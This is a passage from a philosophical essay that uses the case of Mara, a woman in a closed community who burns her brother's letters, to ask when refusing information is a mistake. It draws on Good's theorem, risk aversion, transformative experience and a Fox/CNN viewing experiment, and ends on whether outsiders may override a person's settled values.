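Carlsmith calls the choices that create values "in a sense, 'infallible'", because there is nothing they have to match. If Mara's choice to close inquiry is of that kind, it seems she cannot be mistaken. Carlsmith expects such choices to be necessary throughout reflection, not only once the information is in. This makes it hard for him to avoid the conclusion about Mara by saying that only a well-informed person can create values by choosing. If people may choose before they know everything, there is no obvious amount of knowledge below which Mara's choice stops counting.

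He also admits that he has no worked-out account of how a choice that answers to no standard can be more than arbitrary. He thinks it can at least differ from picking between two identical loaves of bread, because the chooser is not indifferent. Mara is not indifferent, since she cares a great deal about staying, but neither are fanatics or people who have been brainwashed into caring.

One reply is that Mara's choice has authority only over what is valuable relative to her. Carlsmith's view allows her brother to reject her ideal for himself, just as the friend can reject Voldemort's. He can think it a sad waste of a curious woman, and keep writing letters because he values her knowing how he is. But the view doesn't allow him to say that she has missed something that was valuable for her all along, which may be what he wants to say. A realist could say this, but couldn't show him that it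 is true.

The other reply is that Mara can still be wrong about means. A choice is infallible at most in creating an end, and much of what she decided did not create one. She adopted her rule to find the life that suits her best. Whether a lead of four is a good way to do that, when nearly all her informants stayed, depends on facts that she did not create and cannot change by choosing. So does whether leaving would make her ill. If she chose to stay because she falsely believed it would, Carlsmith can call that a mistake without any theory of ideal selves.

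Neither reply works against someone who chooses ignorance as an end. Carlsmith's self-modifier might know exactly what he is giving up, and give it up deliberately and competently. We might object that he has also destroyed his ability to choose again, whereas Carlsmith writes that the sea is still open to anyone who steps back and makes it so. But this objection counts against him only if he values that ability, and on Carlsmith's view nothing requires him to.

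## Whether refusing information is a mistake by the person's own standards

If Mara can be wrong about how to get what she wants, burning her brother's letters may be a mistake even if nobody is entitled to correct her values. She wants to find the life that suits her best, and the letters might help. We can use decision theory to test whether refusing this information is a mistake, given only her own probabilities and values. The result depends on several assumptions about her, and many people who stop inquiring early don't meet at least one of them.

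### Good's theorem

Suppose Mara's choice depends on whether the community's teaching is true. By her own values, staying is worth 10 if the teaching is true and 2 if it is false, and leaving is worth 5 either way. She gives the teaching a probability of 0.8. Staying without investigating is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, which is more than 5, so she stays.

Now suppose she could find out for certain, with no downside, whether the teaching is true. She would stay if it was and leave if it wasn't, so her expected value before checking is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. By her own standards, refusing to check lowers her expected value by 0.6.

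This is an instance of a general theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. The theorem applies to a person who maximizes expected utility, keeps the same values throughout, and updates by conditionalization, which means that when she learns something, her new probability for any claim is the one she previously gave it on the supposition that what she has learned is true. For such a person, free information never lowers expected utility, and it raises expected utility if there is some chance that the information will make her original choice look worse than an alternative.

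The table shows why. Each entry in the first two rows is an option's value in one case multiplied by the probability of that case.

| | Teaching true | Teaching false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Leave | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Best entry in each column | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Without the check, Mara has to pick one row and take its total. With the check, she can pick the better entry in each column. She could still pick the same row every time, so she cannot expect to do worse. If *f*(*j*, *k*) is the entry for option *j* and answer *k*, the theorem says that

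Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*).

Good was answering A. J. Ayer's question about why we should prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

True information can lead people to choose badly, so the theorem is less obvious than it may seem. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to them, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, or 7 on average, so they would stay in. If they learn that it is not raining, going out is worth 10 on average, so they go. If it turns out to be windy, they get 6 and would have been better off not knowing. But before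 they learn whether it is raining, they expect about 9.3 from finding out first, compared with 8 from staying in. Mara's advantage under the theorem is likewise only an expected one, and she may still regret reading a particular letter.

### Checks that cost something or prove little

If checking would do Mara more than 0.6 of harm, perhaps through months of wavering, it is not worth doing. The value of a check also depends on her confidence. If she gives the teaching a probability *p* high enough for her to stay, a perfect check is worth 3(1 − *p*) to her, because it leaves her better off by 3 if the teaching is false. At *p* = 0.95 this is only 0.15.

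An imperfect check is worth less. Suppose she can consult someone who is right 90% of the time, whether or not the teaching is true. If this person said the teaching was false, her probability that it is true would fall to about 0.31, and she would leave. Consulting them is worth 0.14 to her. If they were right only 80% of the time, the same answer would lower her probability to 0.5. Staying would then be worth 6 and leaving 5, so she would stay whatever they said. With her present probabilities and values, asking someone is worthwhile only if they are right more than 87% of the time.

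Good's theorem also assumes that Mara interprets the answer correctly. Pettigrew describes a handkerchief that is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If you ask about its color, the owner says "rose or teal" when it is rose or teal, and "teal or ochre" when it is ochre. You can then take a bet that gains 3 units if the handkerchief is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Without asking, you would decline. If you take the answers at face value, you give teal a probability of one half after either answer, so you always accept the bet and lose a third of a unit on average. But if you know how the owner chooses what to say, you know that "teal or ochre" means ochre, so you decline the bet after that answer and gain a third of a unit on average.

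The elders may likewise tell Mara only true things but choose which ones. If she can't correct for this, she may do better not to ask them. But that is a reason to ask someone else, and it doesn't excuse burning her brother's letters.

### Ignorance that the person values

Sometimes knowing the answer spoils one of the options. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense and can look up the villain first. Looking would spoil the suspense and make the biography the better choice, so the reader reasonably prefers not to look. The proof of Good's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that learning the answer leaves the value of each option unchanged.

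Mara may care about faith in the same way. Suppose she values trusting the teaching without proof, so staying would be worth 9 instead of 10 if a check had confirmed the teaching. She expects 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2 from checking, which is less than she expects from staying without checking. She should refuse the check if certainty would lower the value of staying by more than 0.75.

Wheeler reports a common Bayesian view that such cases are not exceptions, because learning has a hidden downside for the person. A commenter on the crime-novel example similarly suggests that reading a spoiled novel is a different act from reading an unspoiled one. We can describe the case either way, and Mara still has reason to refuse because of what she values.

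Judging refusal by a person's own values can make it look too easy to justify. Pettigrew discusses Jon, who has built his identity around denying that people are changing the climate and would suffer badly if he stopped believing it. Pettigrew concedes that Jon does nothing wrong by his actual values when he avoids the evidence. We can still criticize Jon by asking what he should do if he had the values he ought to have. A subjectivist can use that standard only if it comes from something else Jon cares about, such as his children's safety. If nothing he cares about counts against his attachment to the denial, he makes no mistake by his own standards.

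### Aversion to risk

Good assumed that people judge a gamble by its average value. Lara Buchak's theory lets them give more weight to the worse outcomes. Both theories start with the value of the worst outcome, then add the improvement from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight. The weight in expected utility theory is the probability *x* of getting at least the better outcome, while Buchak's theory uses *r*(*x*), which is smaller than *x* for a cautious person. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, mostly use *r*(*x*) = *x*².

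With this function, staying without a check is worth 2 + 0.8² × 8 = 7.12 to a cautious Mara. A perfect check is worth 5 + 0.8² × 5 = 8.2. Checking gains her 1.08, up from 0.6 before, because it removes the worst outcome. Caution alone gives her no reason to refuse a free and perfect check.

With the person who is right 80% of the time, the result is different. If they said the teaching was false, her probability would again fall to 0.5, but staying would now be worth only 2 + 0.5² × 8 = 4 to her, so she would leave. In half of the cases where she left for this reason, the teaching would be true. Looking ahead, she has a 0.64 chance of 10, a 0.32 chance of 5 and a 0.04 chance of 2. This prospect is worth

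2 + 0.96² × 3 + 0.64² × 5 ≈ 6.81,

which is less than 7.12. She would rather not ask, even though asking is free.

In some situations, the possible gains from evidence do not make up for the risk that it will mislead, as Buchak points out in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010). This is a problem for Mara because she knows she will follow the answer. If she could decide in advance to stay whatever she heard, and stick to that, asking would neither harm nor help her.

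Buchak also suggested that refusing evidence might serve a person's goals and still be a mistake for someone seeking accurate beliefs. A companion theorem by Graham Oddie shows that, for people who maximize expected value, gathering evidence never lowers the expected accuracy of their beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this does not hold for cautious people. If it is rational to weight outcomes in Buchak's way, avoiding evidence can be better even for someone who cares only about accuracy. They leave open whether this makes avoiding evidence respectable or counts against Buchak's theory.

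*Can free evidence be bad?* proves that, under several plausible decision rules, Good's theorem does not extend to people who cannot put a single number on their beliefs. Mara might think only that the probability that the teaching is true is between 0.6 and 0.9, and judge each option by its lowest average value within that range. A perfect check would still help her, since it would let her choose the better option whether the teaching is true or false. Any reason she had to refuse evidence would therefore have to apply to less conclusive evidence.

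### Information that changes the person's values

Suppose instead that looking into the teaching would make Mara leave no matter what she found, because months of questioning would wear away her love of shared worship even if she concluded that the teaching was true. By her present values, looking is then worth 5, which is 3.4 less than staying. She can therefore rationally refuse to look, even though the check is free and perfectly accurate.

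The change does not have to be certain. Let *t* be the probability that looking would change her in this way, and suppose that otherwise she would use the answer as before. She then expects

9(1 − *t*) + 5*t* = 9 − 4*t*,

which is less than 8.4 if *t* is greater than 0.15.

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls experiences of this kind transformative. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something they could not have learned without having it, as tasting an unfamiliar fruit does. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes what they care about, as becoming a parent may. *Effective altruism and transformative experience* (Sebo and Paul, 2019) distinguishes two problems that such experiences create for decisions. First, people cannot predict well beforehand how much the outcome will be worth to them, so Mara's figure of 5 for life outside may be little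 better than a guess. Second, if she can foresee that her values will change, it is unclear whether only the values she has beforehand should count.

Paul, in *The Transformative Experience*, describes a big decision as one in which the current self tries to do what is best for a future self. If the two selves want different things, we need to know whose values decide. Suppose that after the change Mara would value life outside at 9 and staying at 3. She would be glad she had looked, but we still can't justify looking by comparing 9 with 8.4, because each figure reflects a different self's standards and we have no common scale.

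One reason to judge Mara's decision by her present values is that she is making it now, with the concerns she has now. But the same policy would let a boy who cares only about football refuse an education that would make him love music. Using his later values seems kinder to him, but it also favours any change that leaves a person satisfied, including successful brainwashing. Later values don't settle Mara's case either, because staying in the community would shape her as well. After thirty more years there, she would probably be glad she had burned the letters.

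A better approach may be to ask which changes she would accept as improvements. She might welcome losing her love of worship if she had found the teaching false, but dread losing it merely from having spent months asking questions. In the example, she would lose it whatever she found, so the loss would not depend on whether the teaching is true, and she has no reason to treat it as a correction. This defends her refusal, but the approach would be harder to apply in practice. If everyone who looked into the teaching has left, they may all have found it false, or the process of looking may have changed them.

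### Evidence against something the person knows

Mara might give a bolder defence that doesn't depend on costs or on changes in her values. She knows that the teaching is true. Any evidence against a truth is misleading, so she knows that a letter arguing against the teaching would be misleading. People should disregard evidence they know is misleading, so she concludes that she may burn the letter unread.

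This is the dogmatism paradox, which Saul Kripke devised and Gilbert Harman published in 1973. *The Kripke-Harman Dogmatism Paradox* (2011) quotes Harman's statement of it. Each step seems reasonable, but together they would allow anyone who knows something to ignore anything said against it.

Harman replies that acquiring evidence can change what a person knows. Before Mara opens the letter, she may know that the teaching is true, and so know that any evidence against it is misleading. After she reads it, her total evidence may no longer support the teaching well enough for her to know it is true. She would then no longer know that the letter is misleading, so she could not dismiss it on that ground.

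This explains why she can't ignore a letter she has read, but she plans to burn it unread, and she would still have her knowledge afterward. The version of the argument Kripke published in 2011 raises this worry because it concerns what a person may decide now about evidence they might meet later. According to Borges (2015), Kripke's target was the view that knowing something requires eliminating every possibility incompatible with it. Kripke thought this view led to the absurd result that people may discount all evidence against what they know. Borges argues that the reasoning fails even if we accept the view.

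Good's theorem gives another answer. If Mara is certain of the teaching, conditionalization will keep her certain whatever she reads, so she has nothing to fear from the letter. If she is slightly less than certain, say 99% sure, a free and perfect check is worth 0.03 to her. Weaker evidence might be worth nothing, but under Good's assumptions she can't expect it to do harm, because the calculation already includes the chance that it will mislead her. Knowing that the teaching is true is therefore not itself a reason to avoid free evidence against it. She might worry that a clever letter would sway her more than it should, but doubting her ability to weigh evidence is a different reason for burning it.

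Mara's 0.8 is far from certainty, and most of her evidence comes from people who stayed. She therefore has little basis for an argument whose first premise is that she knows.

### Which refusals are mistakes

Mara makes a mistake by her own standards if she refuses a check that she believes is easy and reliable, that could change her decision, and that would not change her values. Refusing to check the elders' story about illness is an example, since a few letters would show whether it is true, and reading about other people's health is unlikely to make her stop loving worship. If she refuses because the answer might be unwelcome, she gives up something she wants for no gain that she recognises.

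Her rule of stopping at a lead of four is harder to fault, because listening longer takes time and disturbs her peace of mind. But the burden of searching does not justify ignoring a visitor who has already started to tell her something relevant, unless hearing it would bring back the wavering she dreads.

Some refusals are reasonable now only because of an earlier mistake. Pettigrew's example is Jim, a climate sceptic who wants only the truth but has ignored or missed evidence he could easily have had. He is now so confident that looking further seems pointless. Suppose that Mara once gave the teaching a probability of 0.5. Staying was still her better option, and a perfect check would have been worth 1.5 to her. If checking had a downside of 0.5, she should have checked. Instead, she heard only from people who stayed and became 95% confident. The same check is now worth 0.15, so by her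 present figures she is right to refuse it. Pettigrew suggests judging Jim by the probabilities he would have had if he had gathered evidence when his own probabilities and values required it. This standard comes from the person's own past probabilities and values, so we can use it to criticize Mara without adding values of our own.

Even that criticism may not apply to Carlsmith's self-modifier, because every check he refused may have threatened a picture of the world that he valued more than the truth. More cautious people may want the truth but fear what inconclusive evidence might lead them to do. If Buchak is right about risk, they can also refuse such evidence without making a mistake.

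The exceptions depend on the person's own estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose the elders tell Mara that anyone who reads a letter from outside soon stops loving the community. If she believes them, she will set *t* far above 0.15, and burning the letters will follow from her values and beliefs with no error in reasoning. But she could check the claim without opening a letter, because it is about what happens to people who read them. Her aunt has read them for years and still comes to worship every morning, and Mara could ask her about it.

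## Whether an uninformed settled state can be told from an informed one

Mara's aunt could tell her whether letters from outside destroy people's love of the community. That would answer one question, but Mara might still wonder whether her settled view as a whole rests on enough of the facts. She can't find out by checking whether she feels sure and content, because she might feel the same if she had heard everything.

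### Signs that both states share

Coherence is a poor guide to how much Mara has missed, because people who have made few judgements can easily make them agree. Her confidence may not help either, though we might expect her to be less sure after four facts than after twenty. Suppose she starts with even odds, and each fact she hears doubles the odds in favour of the life it supports. Her confidence then depends only on how far one side is ahead, and under her rule she stops at a lead of four, however many facts she has heard. At (4, 0), the odds are 16 to 1 that staying is better for her, so she is about 94% sure. At (8, 12), when she has heard all twenty facts, the odds are 16 to 1 that leaving is better, and she is again about 94% sure.

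A lack of regret is no better as a sign that a settled state is informed. Mara cannot regret missing her brother's wedding if she burned the invitation unread. If she had heard all twenty facts and then left, she might miss evening worship for the rest of her life, because she would know what she had given up.

Mara also approves of the way she reached her view. An idealizing subjectivist might use such approval as a test, and trust only procedures that are self-ratifying in this way. Carlsmith objects that this test is too easy to pass, because whatever values a procedure gives people, they can easily approve of it for leading them to pursue those values. Someone who brainwashed a person into caring only about paperclips could probably make the victim look back on the brainwashing as seeing the light.

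Very different procedures can therefore all pass. Mara is grateful for the elders' teaching, but if she had spent a year in the city instead, she might be equally grateful for that. Each version of her would approve of her own route, and we still wouldn't know which to believe. Carlsmith adds that a self-ratifying procedure may have very little to do with what the person cared about before it began. A lack of endorsement also doesn't show that someone is uninformed. If a stranger shouted the contents of her brother's letters through her window, Mara might be much better informed and still think he was wrong to do it.

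### Missing facts and different orders

A more direct test is to tell Mara a true and relevant fact. If it is news to her, she was not fully informed, and if it also changes her mind, the missing fact mattered to her. In the five-fact example, a visitor could run this test by telling Mara the three facts for leaving after she had settled on staying, when the facts she had heard favored staying by two.

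The test can fail if the visitor stops too soon. After one fact Mara would still lean towards staying, and after two she would be undecided. The problem is worse with twenty facts. Suppose Mara is at (4, 0) and twelve of the remaining sixteen facts favour leaving. If the visitor picks four of the sixteen at random, she draws level only if all four favour leaving, which happens about 27% of the time. In the other 73% she still leans towards staying, and a tester who recorded only that would wrongly conclude that she had missed nothing important. A tester who also recorded the size of the lead would do better, because it shrinks in about 76% of cases. But somebody still has to know which facts Mara has missed, and in a closed community perhaps nobody does.

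We could instead have Mara reflect again on the same facts in a different order. With a required lead of two, only one of the ten orders in the five-fact example ends with her staying. If she had decided to stay and we reran her reflection three times in random orders, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one run ended with her leaving. We can't make a real person forget what she has heard, but several people with Mara's upbringing could hear the facts in different orders and compare their conclusions.

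Reruns detect path dependence, which is not quite the same as missing information. If the elders let only the facts in favour of staying reach the community, every rerun ends in staying, whatever order the facts arrive in. Reruns can also disagree when no information is missing. The agents in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's simulations considered every case and still reached different equilibria. When two runs disagree, Mara may have stopped too early in at least one of them, or her values might depend on the order even if she heard everything.

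### How the belief came about

Mara may be able to discover that she is missing facts without discovering what they are. Suppose she learns that the elders choose who speaks at meetings and have never invited anyone who left. She still knows nothing about life outside, but she now has a reason to distrust her picture of it. This is the idea behind the history test, which a belief passes if the believer would still hold it after learning how they came to hold it.

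Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains that the philosopher Raymond Geuss calls a belief "reflectively unacceptable" if the people who hold it would not accept it after proper reflection. Geuss found this idea in the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who wanted to free people from beliefs that kept them in subjection. Bernard Williams turned it into the principle that people's acceptance of a justification for someone's power doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. If citizens accept a government only because its schools and broadcasters indoctrinated them, the justification is circular because the government is using its power to justify its power.

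Mara could easily miss a circle of this kind. If she asks whether the elders' authority fits with everything else she believes, she will find that it does, because the elders ran her school. According to Aytac, this is why Williams thought that comparing a justification with people's present beliefs was not enough, and that people also need some assurance that they have genuine reasons to accept it.

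Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes Williams's test as the counterfactual question of whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. Asking this can give a different result from telling people the history. Mara might learn everything about her schooling and still believe in the elders, although she would never have come to believe in them without it. The counterfactual question is also harder to answer, because a Mara who had never attended the elders' school would differ from the actual one in so many ways that we may have no idea what she would believe.

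An objection to a belief's origin often turns out to be an objection to its truth. *Ideal Speech*, a review of Geuss's work in the London Review of Books, lists three ways of criticizing beliefs that Geuss found in the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. We can show that they are false, that they have origins we would not accept on reflection, or that they have consequences we would not accept. Geuss argues that the Marxist complaint that a belief serves the interests of a class is really a complaint that the belief is false, though it looks like one about origins. Similarly, Mara's discovery about the meetings matters to her mainly because contented members are a biased sample, so the conclusion she drew from them may be wrong.

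The history test can fail in both directions. It can count against true beliefs, such as those of a child who learned the multiplication tables under threat of a beating. It can also pass beliefs it should flag, because Mara has to judge their history by standards she may have learned from the elders. If they taught her that obedience is the best route to truth, she will be reassured to learn that she holds her beliefs out of obedience.

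Aytac also objects that Williams's principle condemns too much. Some people accept a state's claims because its power over others has become part of their own identity. State power has produced their acceptance, which the principle forbids, but the state has not coerced them, so Aytac denies that it dominates them. This is a serious problem for a theory of legitimate government, which was Williams's subject. It matters less for Mara, who wants to know whether her beliefs depend on the facts. Aytac agrees that the principle identifies a fault in how people form beliefs, whatever it implies about domination.

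### Insight and manipulation

All the tests so far assume that we can tell informing someone from merely changing them. If Mara leaves because of what a visitor says, she may have learned something from the visitor's words, or they may only have changed her. Williams (2002), in *Truth and truthfulness*, complains about an old rhetorical device that denies the difference by claiming that argument and truthfulness are really just force and manipulation. He concedes that it can help people see through idealized pictures of argument. But argument is at most a peculiar kind of force, and the device doesn't explain how listening to someone differs from being hit.

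Carlsmith considers one way to draw the line. If a persuader could have convinced you of anything at all, that counts against what they did convince you of. For claims of fact, we can say exactly why. When the elders tell Mara that everyone who leaves falls ill, her odds that this is true should change as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(they say it, if it is true) / P(they say it, if it is false).

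If the elders would say it whether or not people fall ill, the fraction is 1 and their statement should not change her belief. If she believes them anyway, her belief does not depend on whether people fall ill.

A subjectivist cannot assign a value to the fraction for values, because on that view there is no independent truth for the persuasion to track. The criterion also rejects attachments that most people would want to keep. Carlsmith points out that people become attached to their home towns and families partly regardless of what these are like, and would have become attached to others if they had grown up elsewhere. Mara would probably have loved the songs of a different community just as much, but it would be strange to conclude that she has been manipulated into loving the ones she knows.

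Other suspicious changes pass the test because they depend entirely on content. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or logical errors. A different book would not have the same effect. An altruist learns that reading the novel would convert him. He may regard it as a kind of brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would say it had shown him a more compelling way to live.

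In another of Carlsmith's cases, a machine gives people such intense bliss that they come to regard time in it as the highest good. The machine produces the same kind of reward signal in the brain as travel, good food and love, only stronger. Someone who now cares about other things more than pleasure could see the change as an addiction that its victims endorse, or as the discovery of how good these experiences are. Carlsmith asks whether there is an answer but does not offer one.

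If the novel's readers become egoists because they now believe that generous people die young, we can check whether that is true. If they agree with the altruist about every fact and simply care less about others, no further fact will show whether they have gained an insight. A realist can say that there is still a right answer, but a subjectivist has to look to the reader's attitudes, and those from before the novel conflict with those from after it.

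### People who have known both lives

John Stuart Mill proposed in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that we judge which of two pleasures is better by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, it is the more valuable. Mill thought that a contented fool who disagrees with Socrates knows only one side of the question. Like the fool, Mara knows only one side, so she might look for people who have lived both in the community and outside it. They can correct mistakes that come from never having tried something.

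The people Mara can consult may not be typical. Suppose that a hundred members have each spent a year outside. Sixty preferred it and stayed there, and forty preferred the community and came home. Mara meets only the forty, who all tell her to stay, while her brother in the city meets only the sixty, who all tell him he was right to leave. Both have consulted people who have tried both lives, and neither has reason to suspect a problem unless they ask where the others are.

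Experience can also change the person judging. Everyone who has used Carlsmith's machine has known life with and without it and prefers life with it, but that preference is what is in dispute. Mill faced a similar difficulty with people who know the higher pleasures and drift into lower ones. He replied that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they changed. That may often be true, but the elders could say the same of everyone who left. If the elders can disqualify anyone who disagrees, the remaining judges are certain to agree.

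### Agreement among procedures

If no single test is reliable, Mara could use several procedures and see whether they agree. Suppose that she tries three. Each has a 70% chance of recommending what she would choose if she had heard all twenty facts, and beforehand she has no idea which choice that is. If the procedures err independently and all three agree, the chance that they are right is

0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%.

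But she might balance her principles against her judgements, then take a vote among her friends, then spend a week in silent thought, and each time rely on what the elders had told everyone. If the three procedures always err together, their agreement adds nothing, and the chance that they are right remains 70%. A shared bias can make things worse. If it lowers each procedure's chance of being right to 40%, and they otherwise err independently, they are right only about 23% of the time when they agree.

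Agreement between procedures helps most when they draw on different sources. Mara would learn more from one conversation with her brother than from a fourth way of thinking over what the elders said.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

In 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran something close to the exposure test by paying regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, to watch its rival CNN for about a month. They published the results in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. The figures below come from accounts of an earlier draft.

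Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox and very little CNN. CJR (2022) reports that 92% of the participants called themselves Republicans, and by their own estimate they watched about 14 hours of Fox a week. Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that there were 763 participants, with an average age of 54. All of them had said they were willing to watch CNN for pay. Broockman and Kalla offered about 40% of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch it in the evenings from 31 August to 25 September, shortly before the presidential election. The others received no payment for watching.

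The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. Broockman and Kalla quizzed them about the programmes to check that they were watching, and the viewers answered an average of 12.4 of the 15 questions correctly, according to Picot's interview with the two researchers in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. Both groups answered a survey three days after the payments ended and another about two months later.

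In the first survey, the paid group was less likely than the unpaid group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, and more likely to support voting by post. It was also less likely to believe that Donald Trump's campaign was taking serious precautions against COVID-19 at its rallies. It rated Trump 3 points lower on a scale of warmth towards him. It disagreed more strongly, by 0.20 standard deviations, with the statement that Fox would discuss it if Trump did something bad. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average paid viewer would have disagreed more strongly than about 58% of the unpaid group.

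Lempinen reports that the participants remained firmly conservative and that their attitudes to policing, race and climate change hardly moved. Broockman and Kalla found no effect on how people voted for president. Two months later, the participants had almost completely returned to their old viewing habits and opinions.

The first survey is good evidence that the exposure test can work on people with strong views. The viewers changed their minds about several matters of fact and became slightly more critical of a politician they continued to support, so their earlier opinions had depended partly on what they had not heard. Broockman and Kalla had thought that such viewers might resist everything they heard on CNN.

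The return to those opinions is easier to misread as a sign that they were considered views that had survived a challenge. The month of contrary information ended when the payments did, and the viewers went back to the channel that had shaped their opinions in the first place. If their normal viewing is the procedure *F* and their original state is *s*, the payments moved them to another state, and *F* brought them back almost to *s*. A state can recover from a disturbance in this way no matter how little information it contains.

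The experiment bears more on ordinary habits than on idealized reflection. Nobody asked the viewers whether, after careful thought, they approved of getting their news from Fox, and people who refused to watch CNN at any price took no part. Truth or Fiction quotes the researchers as saying they never told the paid group to stop watching Fox. A month of CNN didn't give anyone full information either. Broockman and Kalla told Picot that CNN also filtered the news, giving much less coverage than Fox to Trump's achievements, such as the agreements between Israel, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. A regular CNN viewer paid to watch Fox might also have learned something.

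The fading still matters to how we describe an idealization procedure, because the idealized person has to remember each relevant fact and give it proper weight when they decide, as well as encounter it at some point. Two months later, the viewers may have forgotten some of what they saw or stopped giving it proper weight, so we cannot infer from the later survey what they would think if they remembered everything from both channels.

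### Passing and dismissing the tests

A single fact that changes someone's mind can show that their settled state was uninformed, but to show that a state is fully informed we would have to check every fact that could matter. Suppose there is an even chance that exactly one of the sixteen facts Mara has not heard would change her mind, and that otherwise none would. A visitor tells her twelve of them, chosen at random, and she does not change her mind. If there is a decisive fact, the visitor had a one in four chance of missing it, so the probability that she has yet to hear one falls from 50% to 20%. It reaches zero only when she has heard all sixteen, and to know that she has, she must know that there were sixteen. People thinking about how to live do not have a complete list of the facts that could change their minds.

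The other tests have the same limit. Reruns can agree because every run lacks the same fact, and a person can keep a belief after learning part of its history when learning the rest might change their mind. The more varied the tests, the less likely they are to all miss a serious gap. Passing them can make Mara reasonably confident that she is well informed, but it cannot prove that she is fully informed.

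A closed procedure can also rule out a test before it begins. Peterson and Kagalwala (2021), in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, argue that American partisans judge the other party's news media by negative and inaccurate stereotypes, and seldom see anything that would correct them because they avoid those media. Similarly, PolitiFact quotes Broockman as saying that partisan channels have power partly because their viewers "don't want to watch alternatives". Distrust does not always keep a belief from changing, though. The viewers in Broockman's experiment learned from CNN without coming to think better of it, but they had agreed to watch and had a quiz to pass.

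Mara may have stronger protection. Suppose the elders teach that letters from outside bewitch their readers. If she reads one and wants to leave, they say it has bewitched her. If she reads one and wants to stay, they say the outside world has nothing to offer. They would take either result as support for their teaching, and Mara probably would too if she has accepted it.

Such a warning is sometimes sensible. If a pattern of flashing lights could make anyone believe anything, a well-informed person would refuse to look at it and would rightly ignore the enthusiasm of people who had. Refusing might feel as sensible to that person as burning the letters feels to Mara. We can tell the two refusals apart only by asking what the lights and the letters do. The lights would convince people of one thing as easily as another, but her brother's letters might tell her what he earns, whom he married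 and how often he is ill, and she could check much of that with somebody else.

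## Whether outside judgement can rule the uninformed state out

Suppose a doctor visiting the community does check the elders' story about illness. She compares the health of members with that of people who left, finds no difference, and tells Mara the story is false. She adds that Mara would not really want to stay if she thought about it properly, and that someone ought to get her out. The doctor has made claims about the facts, Mara's ideal values and what other people may do, but her evidence supports only the claim about the facts.

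### From wrong facts to intervention

Mara may have believed the story without relying on it. If she wants the community's life for its own sake, she can drop the belief and stay. Even if she did rely on it, the doctor has shown only that one of her reasons was bad, and she may have others. The doctor needs a further premise about which mistakes disqualify a value to conclude that Mara's settled values are not her ideal. A full-information theorist can supply that premise, but someone who thinks Mara's own standards are final can accept everything the doctor says about health and still reject the conclusion about her values.

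Even if a well-informed Mara would want to leave, it doesn't follow that the doctor may remove her. People enter marriages that their friends rightly think are bad for them, and the friends mostly have no right to stop the wedding. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warns that a helpful person should not act on a guess about a friend's deeper wishes further than the friend would readily agree to. He thinks people are too unreliable at such guesses and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should not override them. Mara has not heard the argument, so his rule as worded does not quite cover her, but both of his reasons for it apply to the doctor.

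A rough calculation shows how much more the doctor needs in order to use force. Let *p* be the probability that an informed Mara would want to leave, *g* what she would gain by leaving if so, *l* what she would lose if not, and *k* the harm of being taken away against her will. Removing her does more good than harm only if

*p* · *g* − (1 − *p*) · *l* > *k*.

If *p* is 0.7 and *g* and *l* are both 4, the left side is 1.6, so a harm of 2 from being forced is enough to rule out forcing her. Showing her the health records does far less harm and leaves the decision to her, so the doctor can justify it on much weaker evidence. Mara may also have a right to decide that holds even when the inequality favours force. The doctor cannot use the inequality to prove her claim about Mara's ideal, because its gains and losses are already measured by the informed Mara's values.

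The doctor's own values may also count against intervening. In a series of essays on AI, Carlsmith discusses the worry that people who want to align AI with human values are trying to control the future too tightly. He reminds them that their values include tolerance and helpfulness towards those who value other things. A doctor who cares about tolerance has a reason to leave Mara alone even if Mara is wrong.

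An outsider can refuse to help someone without stopping them. If Carlsmith's self-modifier needs a surgeon to make his ignorance permanent, the surgeon can decline without forcing him to learn anything. Yudkowsky thinks a genie that explains why a man's wish is dangerous and then grants it anyway would be no help to him. An outsider may also sometimes intervene without any opinion about a person's ideal values. If Mara's children are drinking from a poisoned well, the doctor can have it closed whatever Mara would value on reflection.

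### Idealized by which procedure?

When Mara answers that she has thought about her rule and approves of it, the doctor may reply, "You wouldn't want that procedure if you were more idealized." Carlsmith considers this reply circular. The doctor has to say what would make Mara more idealized. If the answer is hearing all twenty facts, the doctor has assumed the procedure that Mara rejects. If the answer is following Mara's own rule, the reply is false, because Mara still approves of the rule after following it.

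A club can get into the same position. Suppose five of its nine members want to decide things by simple majority, and four want every change to need six votes. If the club uses simple majority, the members vote to keep it by five to four. If it requires six votes, the proposal to switch to simple majority gets only five and fails. Each rule survives a vote held under it, so the members cannot find out which is better by voting under the better rule, because they would first have to know which one that is.

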